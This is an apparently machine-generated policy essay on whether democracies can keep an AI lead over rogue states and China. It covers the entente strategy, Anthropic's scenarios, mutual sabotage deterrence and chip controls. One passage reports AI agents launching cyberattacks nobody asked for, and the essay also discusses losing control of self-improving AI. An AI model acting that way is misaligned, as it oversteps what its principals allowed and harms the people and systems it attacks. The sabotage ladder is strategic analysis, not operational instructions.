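# Whether leading states can develop advanced AI first and use it to stay far ahead of rogue states

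## What is claimed, and what has to be true for it to hold

Some officials, company heads and strategists in the United States and allied countries argue that responsible, technically advanced states will build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems before hostile states can, and that this head start will protect them from governments such as those of North Korea and Iran. The argument combines a forecast of who will have which systems, and when, with a theory of what the better system lets a government do to an enemy or stop an enemy from doing.

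Mateusz, who analysed the argument in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates its rise in this form to 2024 and credits two essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of its rival OpenAI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

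Advocates propose using a lead for defence, intelligence, and the infiltration of hostile systems. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and thinks automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. A more modest defence is to find and fix flaws in one's own software before an attacker finds them.

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper on the intelligence use, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will shorten the time a state can keep a secret. The secret may concern people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, or the physical world, such as an unpublished encryption method. In the extreme case, they suggest, a model might reconstruct roughly what ministers said in private without any spying or leaks. They leave open whether AI will make secrets shorter-lived, and an enemy could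 use AI to make the same kinds of inference. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom they interviewed, warned that hostile states could detect American operations from the patterns in them.

The most far-reaching claims are about infiltration. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that could shut down the armed forces of a state without comparable AI, and swarms of mouse-sized drones that could find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. Both are projections about machines far more advanced than any that existed when he wrote.

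One version of the claim concerns South Korea's lead over a single hostile state, North Korea. In the newspaper column *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim, a professor of international relations at Seoul National University, writes that this version assumed the North had nuclear weapons but no AI, so the South could use its technical superiority to deter a nuclear attack. Kim thinks this assumption is weakening.

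### Leading states, rogue states and great-power rivals

The leading states are the United States and the allies that hold the strongest AI models and the supply of chips those models depend on. A frontier model is one with general capability at or near the highest at the time. According to Pruet and colleagues, only a few countries produce frontier models, although many groups are not far behind.

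"Rogue state" is a much looser term. Robert Litwak, whose criticism of rogue-state policy the Wilson Center reported, traces the idea of a "pariah" or "outlaw" state to the 1970s. *Rogue States*, by the historian Matthew Frakes, follows the idea from the early Reagan years to the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when American officials needed a framework to replace the containment of the Soviet Union. According to the Hoover Institution, President Clinton was the first to use the phrase officially, in a Brussels speech about missiles from Iran and Libya. Soon afterward, his national security adviser named Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as such regimes in *Confronting Backlash States* (Lake, 1994) and called for containing and eventually transforming them.

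O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, lists the behaviour that observers associated with those five countries: pursuit of weapons of mass destruction, support for terrorism, disregard for human rights, and open hostility to the United States. No objective test put them in one category. She objects that the label was a term of abuse with little analytical content. It helped win domestic support for hard policies, but it also encouraged Washington to treat very different governments alike. It implied that these countries were beyond rehabilitation, which left punishment as the only policy. The Clinton administration came to a similar view. On 19 June 2000, the day it eased some sanctions on North Korea, its spokesman told reporters that the category had "outlived its usefulness" (U.S. Department of State, *Daily Press Briefing*, 2000). The administration replaced it with "states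 of concern", a change that Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, called welcome and overdue.

President George W. Bush spoke in 2002 of an "axis of evil", and the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017) brought back the older phrase "rogue states". Its chapter on preserving peace through strength uses the phrase for Iran and North Korea. It distinguishes them from China and Russia, which it calls "revisionist powers", and from jihadists and other groups that operate across borders.

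The label "rogue state" has faults, but it points to a difference that matters here, and the spokesman who tried to retire the term in 2000 described that difference well. A reporter asked him whether missile defence still had a purpose if there were no more rogue states. He replied that some countries developing missiles "do not appear to be bound by the traditional strategic stability" that treaties had built up between the United States and Russia. North Korea and Iran, together with Iran's armed proxies, are outside the main security bargains and under heavy sanctions. A great-power rival, by contrast, is a hostile or competing state that can build near-frontier AI for itself, which today means China.

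American planners already treat the two separately. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 has its own subsections for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (McBrien 2026, *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy*). According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, North Korea appears in the strategy mainly as a threat to South Korea and Japan, and Washington's own concern is missiles that could reach the American homeland.

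Writers on AI often blur the line between rogue states and a major rival such as China. Aschenbrenner builds his case for urgency on China: it can make adequate chips, add power stations faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms. He then warns of North Korean bioweapons and of rogue states close behind the leaders. Of his three points about China, only the one about theft also applies to North Korea, and it leads to a different policy, because preventing theft is a different task from outbuilding an industrial power.

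### What it means to have a capability

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, which developers call its weights. Training sets these numbers and takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the time spent using them. According to figures from Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of recent years took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest of 2010. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which means giving it questions and tasks.

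Running a model costs far less than training it, but the cost of running one has come to matter more. In autumn 2024 developers announced that models perform better on many difficult problems when they use more computing to reason before answering. Two states with identical weights can therefore get unequal results if one has many more chips. Pruet and colleagues consider it one of the large unknowns whether ten times the computing power would let a country make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They add that output on this scale has not yet changed the foundations of national power.

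A state can come to have a capability in three ways.

- It can build the model, which takes advanced chips, electricity, data and skilled people. China can do this. North Korea cannot, in Kim's judgement, because it lacks the chips and has too little data and power.
- It can copy a model that someone else has built. The easiest case is an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download it, run it and strip out its safeguards. A state can also steal unpublished weights, or train a model of its own on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation.
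- It can rent access, as any customer of a commercial AI service does. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that information technology workers linked to North Korea were using commercial AI services abroad to write code, disguise their identities and complete technical assignments, as Kim recounts.

The kind of control leading states keep over advanced AI depends on how a rogue state gets access to it. A company that sells access can monitor a customer and close the account, at least if it works out who the customer is, but nobody can recall a model file once it has been published.

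The three routes also complicate the idea of a lead. Lead time is the number of months between the leader first having a capability and a given follower having it, so it can differ for every follower and every capability. The United States might stay ahead of North Korea indefinitely in the ability to build a frontier model, but its lead in possessing a model of a given strength ends when someone publishes an equivalent or steals the weights.

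### The argument in five steps

Mateusz observes that advocates of an AI race usually argue that racing is America's best bet, but assume that a decisive AI system is possible, that American dominance would be good, and that the United States can build one soon enough to justify the expense. Those assumptions concern a contest with China for the future of the world. The claim about rogue states depends on its own five premises, all of which must be true.

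1. Leading states get there first. So far the first to reach each important threshold have been the developers with the most computing power. Abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have also tended to improve together, so whoever is first in one is likely to be first in many. Few people doubt this step where the follower is North Korea. Where it is China, they do.
2. They keep the lead. This depends on whether followers can copy or rent what they cannot build.
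3. They turn the lead into usable advantage. A model in a company's data centre protects nobody until armed forces, intelligence services and utilities put it to work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared the problem to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut.
4. The advantage is enough to prevent serious harm.
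5. Getting it does not create a worse danger than the one it removes.

The most demanding standard for a sufficient lead is "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage Mateusz quotes, Bostrom defines it as a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A government needs far less than that to keep its power stations running and its cities free from attack, but a large lead that is not decisive guarantees less than one might expect.

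Iraq illustrates both points. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. Mateusz points instead to the later American war in Iraq, and to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where overwhelming superiority did not produce the political result the United States wanted. He calls all three abject failures, which is too sweeping for Iraq, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. But a lead that is enough to defeat an army in the open can still fail to control what happens afterwards, so whether a lead is sufficient depends on what it is meant to achieve. Preventing attacks is a demanding goal, because it fails if even one serious attack succeeds.

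The last step concerns how other states react. Pruet and colleagues describe two states, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a reason to strike while it still can if they arrive abruptly and bring decisive advantage. Kim fears that North Korea might also act preemptively, even with nuclear weapons, if it saw South Korea's AI as a serious threat to its arsenal.

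A hypothetical case shows how the links depend on one another. Suppose a hostile state that cannot build frontier models wants to black out a leading state's cities. The leading state has a model that can find flaws in its power grid's software, and it plans to repair them before anyone can use them. The plan fails if a great-power rival finds the flaws first and passes them on, or if an equally capable model is published before the repairs are done, because the attacker can download it. It also fails if the utilities that receive the warnings have no staff to act on them or cannot take old equipment out of service. Even if the utilities repair nearly everything, the attacker could still black out the cities through one substation they missed, or with cheap drones that no software patch can stop. The leading state might also break into the attacker's military networks to prevent the blackout.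 If the attacker mistakes the intrusion for the start of a strike on its nuclear forces and fires them, the damage would be far worse than a blackout.

All five steps have to hold, so being confident in each one separately can make the whole argument seem more likely than it is. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole argument would have about a 59 per cent chance (0.9 to the fifth power). At 80 per cent a step, it would have about a 33 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real chances, and most of the steps can hold partly. For example, a grid with half its flaws repaired is safer than one with none repaired.

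### Four positions

People who disagree about the claim mostly disagree about particular steps. Amodei, who calls his approach an entente strategy, and Aschenbrenner want a coalition of democracies to build advanced AI first and stay well ahead. This requires above all that the lead last and that it be large enough to be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue states but only deterring great powers. It argues that a bid for dominance over a rival like China would provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Others expect every lead to run out as capabilities spread, so they focus on using the months it provides to prepare defences. Opponents of racing reject the final step because they think the race itself, with its risks of war, of losing control of AI systems and of concentrating power in a few hands, is more dangerous than the states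 it is supposed to guard against.

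## The case for building first and keeping a wide lead

Amodei first proposed the entente strategy in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An entente is an understanding between states to act together. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the research institute RAND uses the same name for it, and that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

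Under the plan, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, from chip-making machines to finished data centres, and scales up quickly by training larger models on more chips. It also denies its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment so that they fall further behind. The coalition uses its better AI to gain military superiority, which makes it dangerous to oppose. It then offers a share of the benefits, such as medicines and economic growth, to countries that join and support its aims, which gives them a reason not to stay outside.

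Research from outside the AI companies supports the emphasis on speed and partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, modelled the finances of data centres and found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would. It also concluded that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

### How Amodei revised the strategy

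Amodei (2026) argued in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that coming second in developing powerful AI would be unsafe. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at once. If one country's military controlled such a system and no other country had an equivalent, he writes, the result would resemble a war between humans and mice.

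He doubts that nuclear weapons or better defences would keep a country safe if it lacked powerful AI. Nuclear weapons might fail to deter an attacker whose AI could locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He admits that such attacks may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. Better defences, such as drones to fight drones, would work only if the defender had AI about as good as the attacker's.

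He therefore wants the United States to sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, which he calls perhaps the most important single step. China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he thinks powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. He also wants democracies to use AI in their armed forces and intelligence services, partly to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". His one limit is that democracies should not use AI for defence in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that he considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad.

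Rogue states play almost no part in this reasoning. When Amodei ranks the actors most likely to seize power with AI, China comes first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He mentions North Korea there only to note that it has no significant AI industry. Presumably a coalition strong enough to contain China could also contain a much weaker country, though the reader has to infer this. But a weaker country might rely on a single terrible weapon instead of trying to match the coalition's forces.

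In June 2026 he turned the sketch of a coalition into something closer to terms of membership. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that members should:

- share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety rules for AI, and track terrorists and other misusers together;
- defend one another, pooling cyberdefences, drones, intelligence and classified computing power;
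- spread the medical and economic benefits of AI among themselves, and cooperate if it causes mass unemployment;
- refuse to use AI for repression.

Each country in the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards. Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually, but he thinks even a partial coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

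His largest change, in September 2026, concerned speed. In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun helping to build its own successors, which he believed had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

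His new plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, although in January he had said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants chip restrictions and protection against model theft, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He had already suggested in January that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer of a few years to "spend" on building AI more carefully. But each month the coalition uses for caution shortens the lead that is supposed to give it military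 superiority.

### Why Aschenbrenner thinks months could be decisive

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes a stronger claim about how much a short lead could matter. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. He expects AI systems to eventually take over AI research, and progress would then speed up sharply in what he calls an intelligence explosion. A developer a few months ahead at that point might have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had systems at roughly human level.

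He expects the same speed-up in weapons research, with a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, he argues, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The claim that a lead of "mere months" could be enough depends on two further assumptions. The intelligence explosion would have to be rapid, and the first superintelligent systems would have to be dangerous before anyone had used them to build new factories or weapons, for instance because they could hack and disable an enemy's armed forces. Aschenbrenner calls this plausible but acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how many practical obstacles could slow things down. Even then, if the rival's own explosion comes a few months later, the leader has only those months to act.

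He writes that authoritarian powers such as China could use superintelligence for world conquest, while rogue states "could use it to threaten annihilation". He expects North Korea and Iran to steal the weights of such a system if AI companies protect weights as poorly as he thought they did in 2024. He does not expect either country to train its own.

Aschenbrenner's main example is biological weapons. The United States assesses that North Korea has a national programme to develop and produce them, but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner guesses that the main constraint is what the country's small group of top scientists can achieve, and asks what would happen if millions of superintelligent systems joined them. The figure of millions is doubtful, because a country with few chips could run only a small number of copies unless it found computing power abroad.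 A small number could still be dangerous if each was better than the best human biologist and the state had a working laboratory.

This part of Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on security than on speed, as he accepts. He expected important discoveries to leak within 12 to 24 months, and wanted AI companies to lock down their systems before that happened.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

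*2028*, a May 2026 policy paper from Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. The company thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act quickly. They would have to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese developers from evading them, and curb distillation.

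In the first of two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a wide lead over China, which does not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. Security teams use the better models to fix weaknesses in American and allied networks, and the American advantage deters aggression. Because the United States has the best AI, other countries want to be its partners, which enlarges both the coalition and the market for American models. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing in talks on AI and trade.

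In the second scenario, governments leave the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate systems to much of the world. Its military hackers gain access to more of the infrastructure that the United States and other countries depend on. Democracies have no security advantage over China in AI, although they developed the technology first.

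American models are still the best in this second scenario, so Anthropic does not claim that being first is enough. It names four areas of competition: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable through economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important, but thinks a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them better.

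The forecast of a longer lead depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of the production plans of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei, its Chinese rival. It projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured by total processing performance. These figures do not measure the compute available to each country's AI developers, because Google and Amazon also make chips and Chinese developers also use American chips, including some in data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a separate estimate for whole countries, in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls were stricter.

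Anthropic's paper bases this case entirely on China and does not mention North Korea or Iran, but one of its points also applies to them. Chinese developers often release open-weight models that have dangerous uses, so slowing China down would limit what a rogue state could download, at least until a developer elsewhere published an equally strong model.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this strategy because it sells frontier models, wants Washington to promote American AI abroad, and competes with cheaper Chinese alternatives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion while it was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. It also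 reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of spreading fear to influence regulation. Amodei rejects the accusation.

These interests are a reason to check the company's figures, but people who do not run AI companies also support the case. In a Hoover Institution paper, Zelikow (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. His proposal starts with defence, and he wants it to serve the intelligence and defence needs of a whole coalition, since other governments will put their own interests first.

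### What would make a lead last

Anthropic expects a lead in chips to produce a lead in algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of each chip. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, so its algorithms improve faster and multiply what its chips can do. As AI models take over more of the research, a developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

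Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower. Its algorithms become twice as efficient each year, while the follower's become 1.5 times as efficient. After two years, the leader's effective advantage has grown from tenfold to almost eighteenfold, or 10 × (2 ÷ 1.5)². If the follower then obtains the leader's algorithms, the advantage falls back to tenfold.

Amodei fears that the process could produce a "runaway advantage", in which the leader keeps extending its lead and others find it hard to catch up. In January he wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and already speeding up its research substantially. This is a company head's account of his own firm, and it is evidence that progress is accelerating, which could happen without the leader pulling away, because followers can also use AI in their research. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use American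 models for this purpose.

It is unclear from current figures how strongly an advantage in compute compounds. An enormous gap in chip production has so far given American developers a lead of perhaps several months. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close because they obtain American chips and copy American models. But following may also take fewer resources than leading, because a follower already knows that a goal is achievable and often which approach worked. Better enforcement should lengthen the lead if leaks are the main cause, but if following simply takes fewer resources, the lead could remain short even with perfect enforcement.

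The other reason to expect a lasting lead is that complex military technology is hard to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) contrast Germany, which soon built battleships to match Britain's newest type before the First World War, with China, which struggled a century later to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber-espionage. They argue that as weapons have become more complex, more of the knowledge needed to make them lies in the experience of engineers and organisations, which is hard to obtain by spying.

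Chip-making fits the argument well. As Anthropic points out, China began investing heavily in its chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. It still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and it cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

A lack of practical know-how is a weak barrier to the spread of AI models, because a thief can run a finished model without knowing how it was trained. Aschenbrenner doubts that it will hold China back even in training models. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he writes that large training runs take skills people learn only by doing, but that Chinese engineers already have them, and that someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour's phone call. That call would be of little use to North Korea, which could not train a frontier model anyway.

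A lead is thus likely to last longest in chip-making and be most fragile in finished models. That helps more against China, which needs chips to compete, than against rogue states, which would look for a finished model.

### The US government's version

President Trump also wants to stay ahead, but he does not share Amodei's wish to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump opposed calls for slower development because, he argued, the United States must not lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. In its May paper, Anthropic warns against this view. It describes a continuing contest for advantage, and says the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good.

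The administration's main policy statement is its AI Action Plan of July 2025. One of its aims, which Anthropic quotes with approval, is "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software that work together. If other countries run their economies on American systems, Chinese suppliers lose customers and influence.

Amodei supports selling chips to friendly countries but objects to using the same reasoning to justify selling them to China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, made access to advanced chips his main point. He said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain and extend the American lead.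 In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in foreign data centres, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

The US government has also begun to organise allies. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* describes Pax Silica, a coalition of the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom formed to safeguard supplies from critical minerals to semiconductors and data centres. The Atlantic Council links Pax Silica to the recent US National Cyber Strategy, which prioritised securing AI systems and their data and infrastructure. The coalition resembles the first part of the entente strategy, but Amodei would ask more of its members, above all that they reject AI-powered repression.

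### From a lead to lasting security

Supporters of a wide lead say much more about how to get one than about how it would make anyone permanently safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges Amodei on this point. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter attack. But he asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, why models should count for more than factories, energy, logistics and alliances, and how China would react if the United States came close to overwhelming superiority.

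Some of the arguments for keeping a lead are thin. In its first scenario, Anthropic states that America's advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but doesn't explain what the United States would threaten to do or why an enemy would believe it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues more modestly that extending the lead over China would give the United States more leverage and more time to manage the risks of AI. Both are useful, but the United States would lose them if it lost its lead.

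The best answer comes from Aschenbrenner, who proposes in *Situational Awareness* that the United States use its lead to negotiate a settlement. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win. His model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. Amodei's coalition could run such a deal and use its control of chips to penalize countries that broke it.

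Such a deal could outlast the lead that produced it, so it is a real answer to Bauschard, but it has three weaknesses. First, adversaries would have to believe the promise of non-interference, which would be hard if the coalition also followed Amodei's advice to disrupt autocracies from the inside. Second, Aschenbrenner himself argues that AI arms control is unstable as long as a state could cheat and gain a decisive advantage through a secret crash programme, so the settlement would need either continued American superiority or very good inspection. Third, the nuclear precedent is least encouraging for rogue states. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite overwhelming American military superiority.

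## The case for denying rogue states and deterring great powers instead of dominating them

Aschenbrenner's settlement depends on China seeing that it will lose and accepting terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect China to attack the winning project instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They want the United States to stop trying to dominate China and rely on mutual deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. The great powers would also deny advanced chips, dangerous model weights and unrestricted AI services to terrorists and small pariah states, which they group together as "rogue actors".

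Under this strategy, the United States would still compete. It would make AI chips at home, so that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could not cut off its supply, and build drones without relying on Chinese parts. It would forgo only a bid for a lead so large that rivals would be at its mercy.

### Why a great power would not wait

If the United States were close to building superintelligence, China would have reason to stop the project even without knowing whether American engineers could keep control of the system. If they kept control, the United States might soon be able to dictate terms to China, and if they lost it, China would face the same runaway system as everyone else.

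Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals but leave them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might provide it. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear threat as well, perhaps by revealing the locations of submarines and mobile launchers. Of the two, only a strategic monopoly comes close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

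*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all AI research without people. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. The paper argues that developers who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

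One precedent cited for preventive action is that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but they decided against it. In the years after 1945 when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union built its own rather than attack. A state that is behind may prefer catching up to sabotage, especially if the gap is small. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that using AI to build better AI could quickly turn a gap of months into an enormous one.

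### The ladder of sabotage

The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project could escalate in steps:

1. Espionage: spies read the developer's internal messages and get into its buildings and its employees' phones.
2. Covert sabotage: hackers or insiders steal weights, degrade a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer may not realise that anyone is to blame.
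3. Overt cyberattack: the attacker deletes code, or disables a data centre or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Physical attack: missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. Wider hostilities: the attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it. They conclude that MAIM is already the default, whether or not any government adopts it as policy.

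"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that governments would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Each side would tell the other how it would respond to particular actions. Both would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from data centres that serve ordinary customers. The paper expresses the hope that the standoff would eventually give way to a slow process of AI improving AI, under international supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits.

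A shorter version of the argument, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes MAIM as designed partly to "maintain strategic advantage". A reader in Beijing could reasonably read that as a disguised plan to preserve the American lead.

### Denying AI to rogue actors

Deterrence influences a government's intentions by making it fear the consequences of acting. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter, so they want to limit what these actors can do. Their model is the control of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb.

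Under this plan, governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were in their recorded locations, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Governments would also verify that owners had scrapped old chips. Changes to firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, could make the chip shut down if it crossed a forbidden border or stopped receiving regular authorisation. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays.

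To protect model weights, companies would vet employees and restrict access to the files, and governments would share intelligence about hackers. The plan also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies that sell access to models would filter dangerous requests and verify the identity of customers who wanted help with sensitive biology. The plan relies on several barriers because its authors expect each to fail sometimes.

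The comparison between AI chips and uranium works better for training models than for running them. Good tracking could keep North Korea from assembling the huge number of chips that training takes. But a thief can copy a finished model's weights, which nobody can do with uranium, and run the model on far fewer chips.

The paper proposes a deliberately modest standard for protecting model weights. Companies should be able to stop well-funded terrorists, and employees who would leak a model out of conviction, but need not be able to stop the most capable states. A superpower can put pressure on a researcher who goes home to visit family, which a terrorist group can rarely do. Closing every such route could take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and moving everyone else to an isolated site. The paper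 argues that this would damage American AI more than it protected it, and might provoke the sabotage it was meant to prevent. It treats the publication of a dangerous model as a greater worry than theft by China, because terrorists are far more likely than China to make biological weapons.

North Korea falls between the two standards. It would count as a rogue actor in the paper's terms, but its hackers work for a government and, by the paper's account, have taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. A company that is secure against terrorists could therefore still lose its model weights to North Korea.

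The reason for preferring denial to deterrence also applies poorly to North Korea. A cult that wants to start a pandemic may have nothing it fears losing, but the North Korean government has a country to rule. Denial would still be useful against it, but deterrence could also help.

### Whether China would help

Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China would both want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, because an engineered pandemic could kill people in both countries and neither could reliably deter the people who might start one. Washington cooperated with both Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons for similar reasons. After the Soviet collapse, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped secure poorly guarded Russian uranium and chemical weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States began tracking its own chips as carefully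 as uranium, it could encourage China to do the same.

The argument is convincing for terrorists but weaker for rogue states. China is North Korea's treaty ally and main trading partner. China might refuse to let North Korea have a model that could design a virus, yet tolerate one that helped it rob foreign banks. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 offers a chance to test how far their interests overlap. If the argument is right, the two governments should find it easier to agree to keep chips and dangerous model weights from third parties than to limit their own projects.

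Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject agreements of this kind. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, they argue that arms control depends on counting and capping weapons, which makes no sense for AI. A single model might do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help with protein design in one day, and an inspector would see no change. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles, while American law would hold American companies to the terms.

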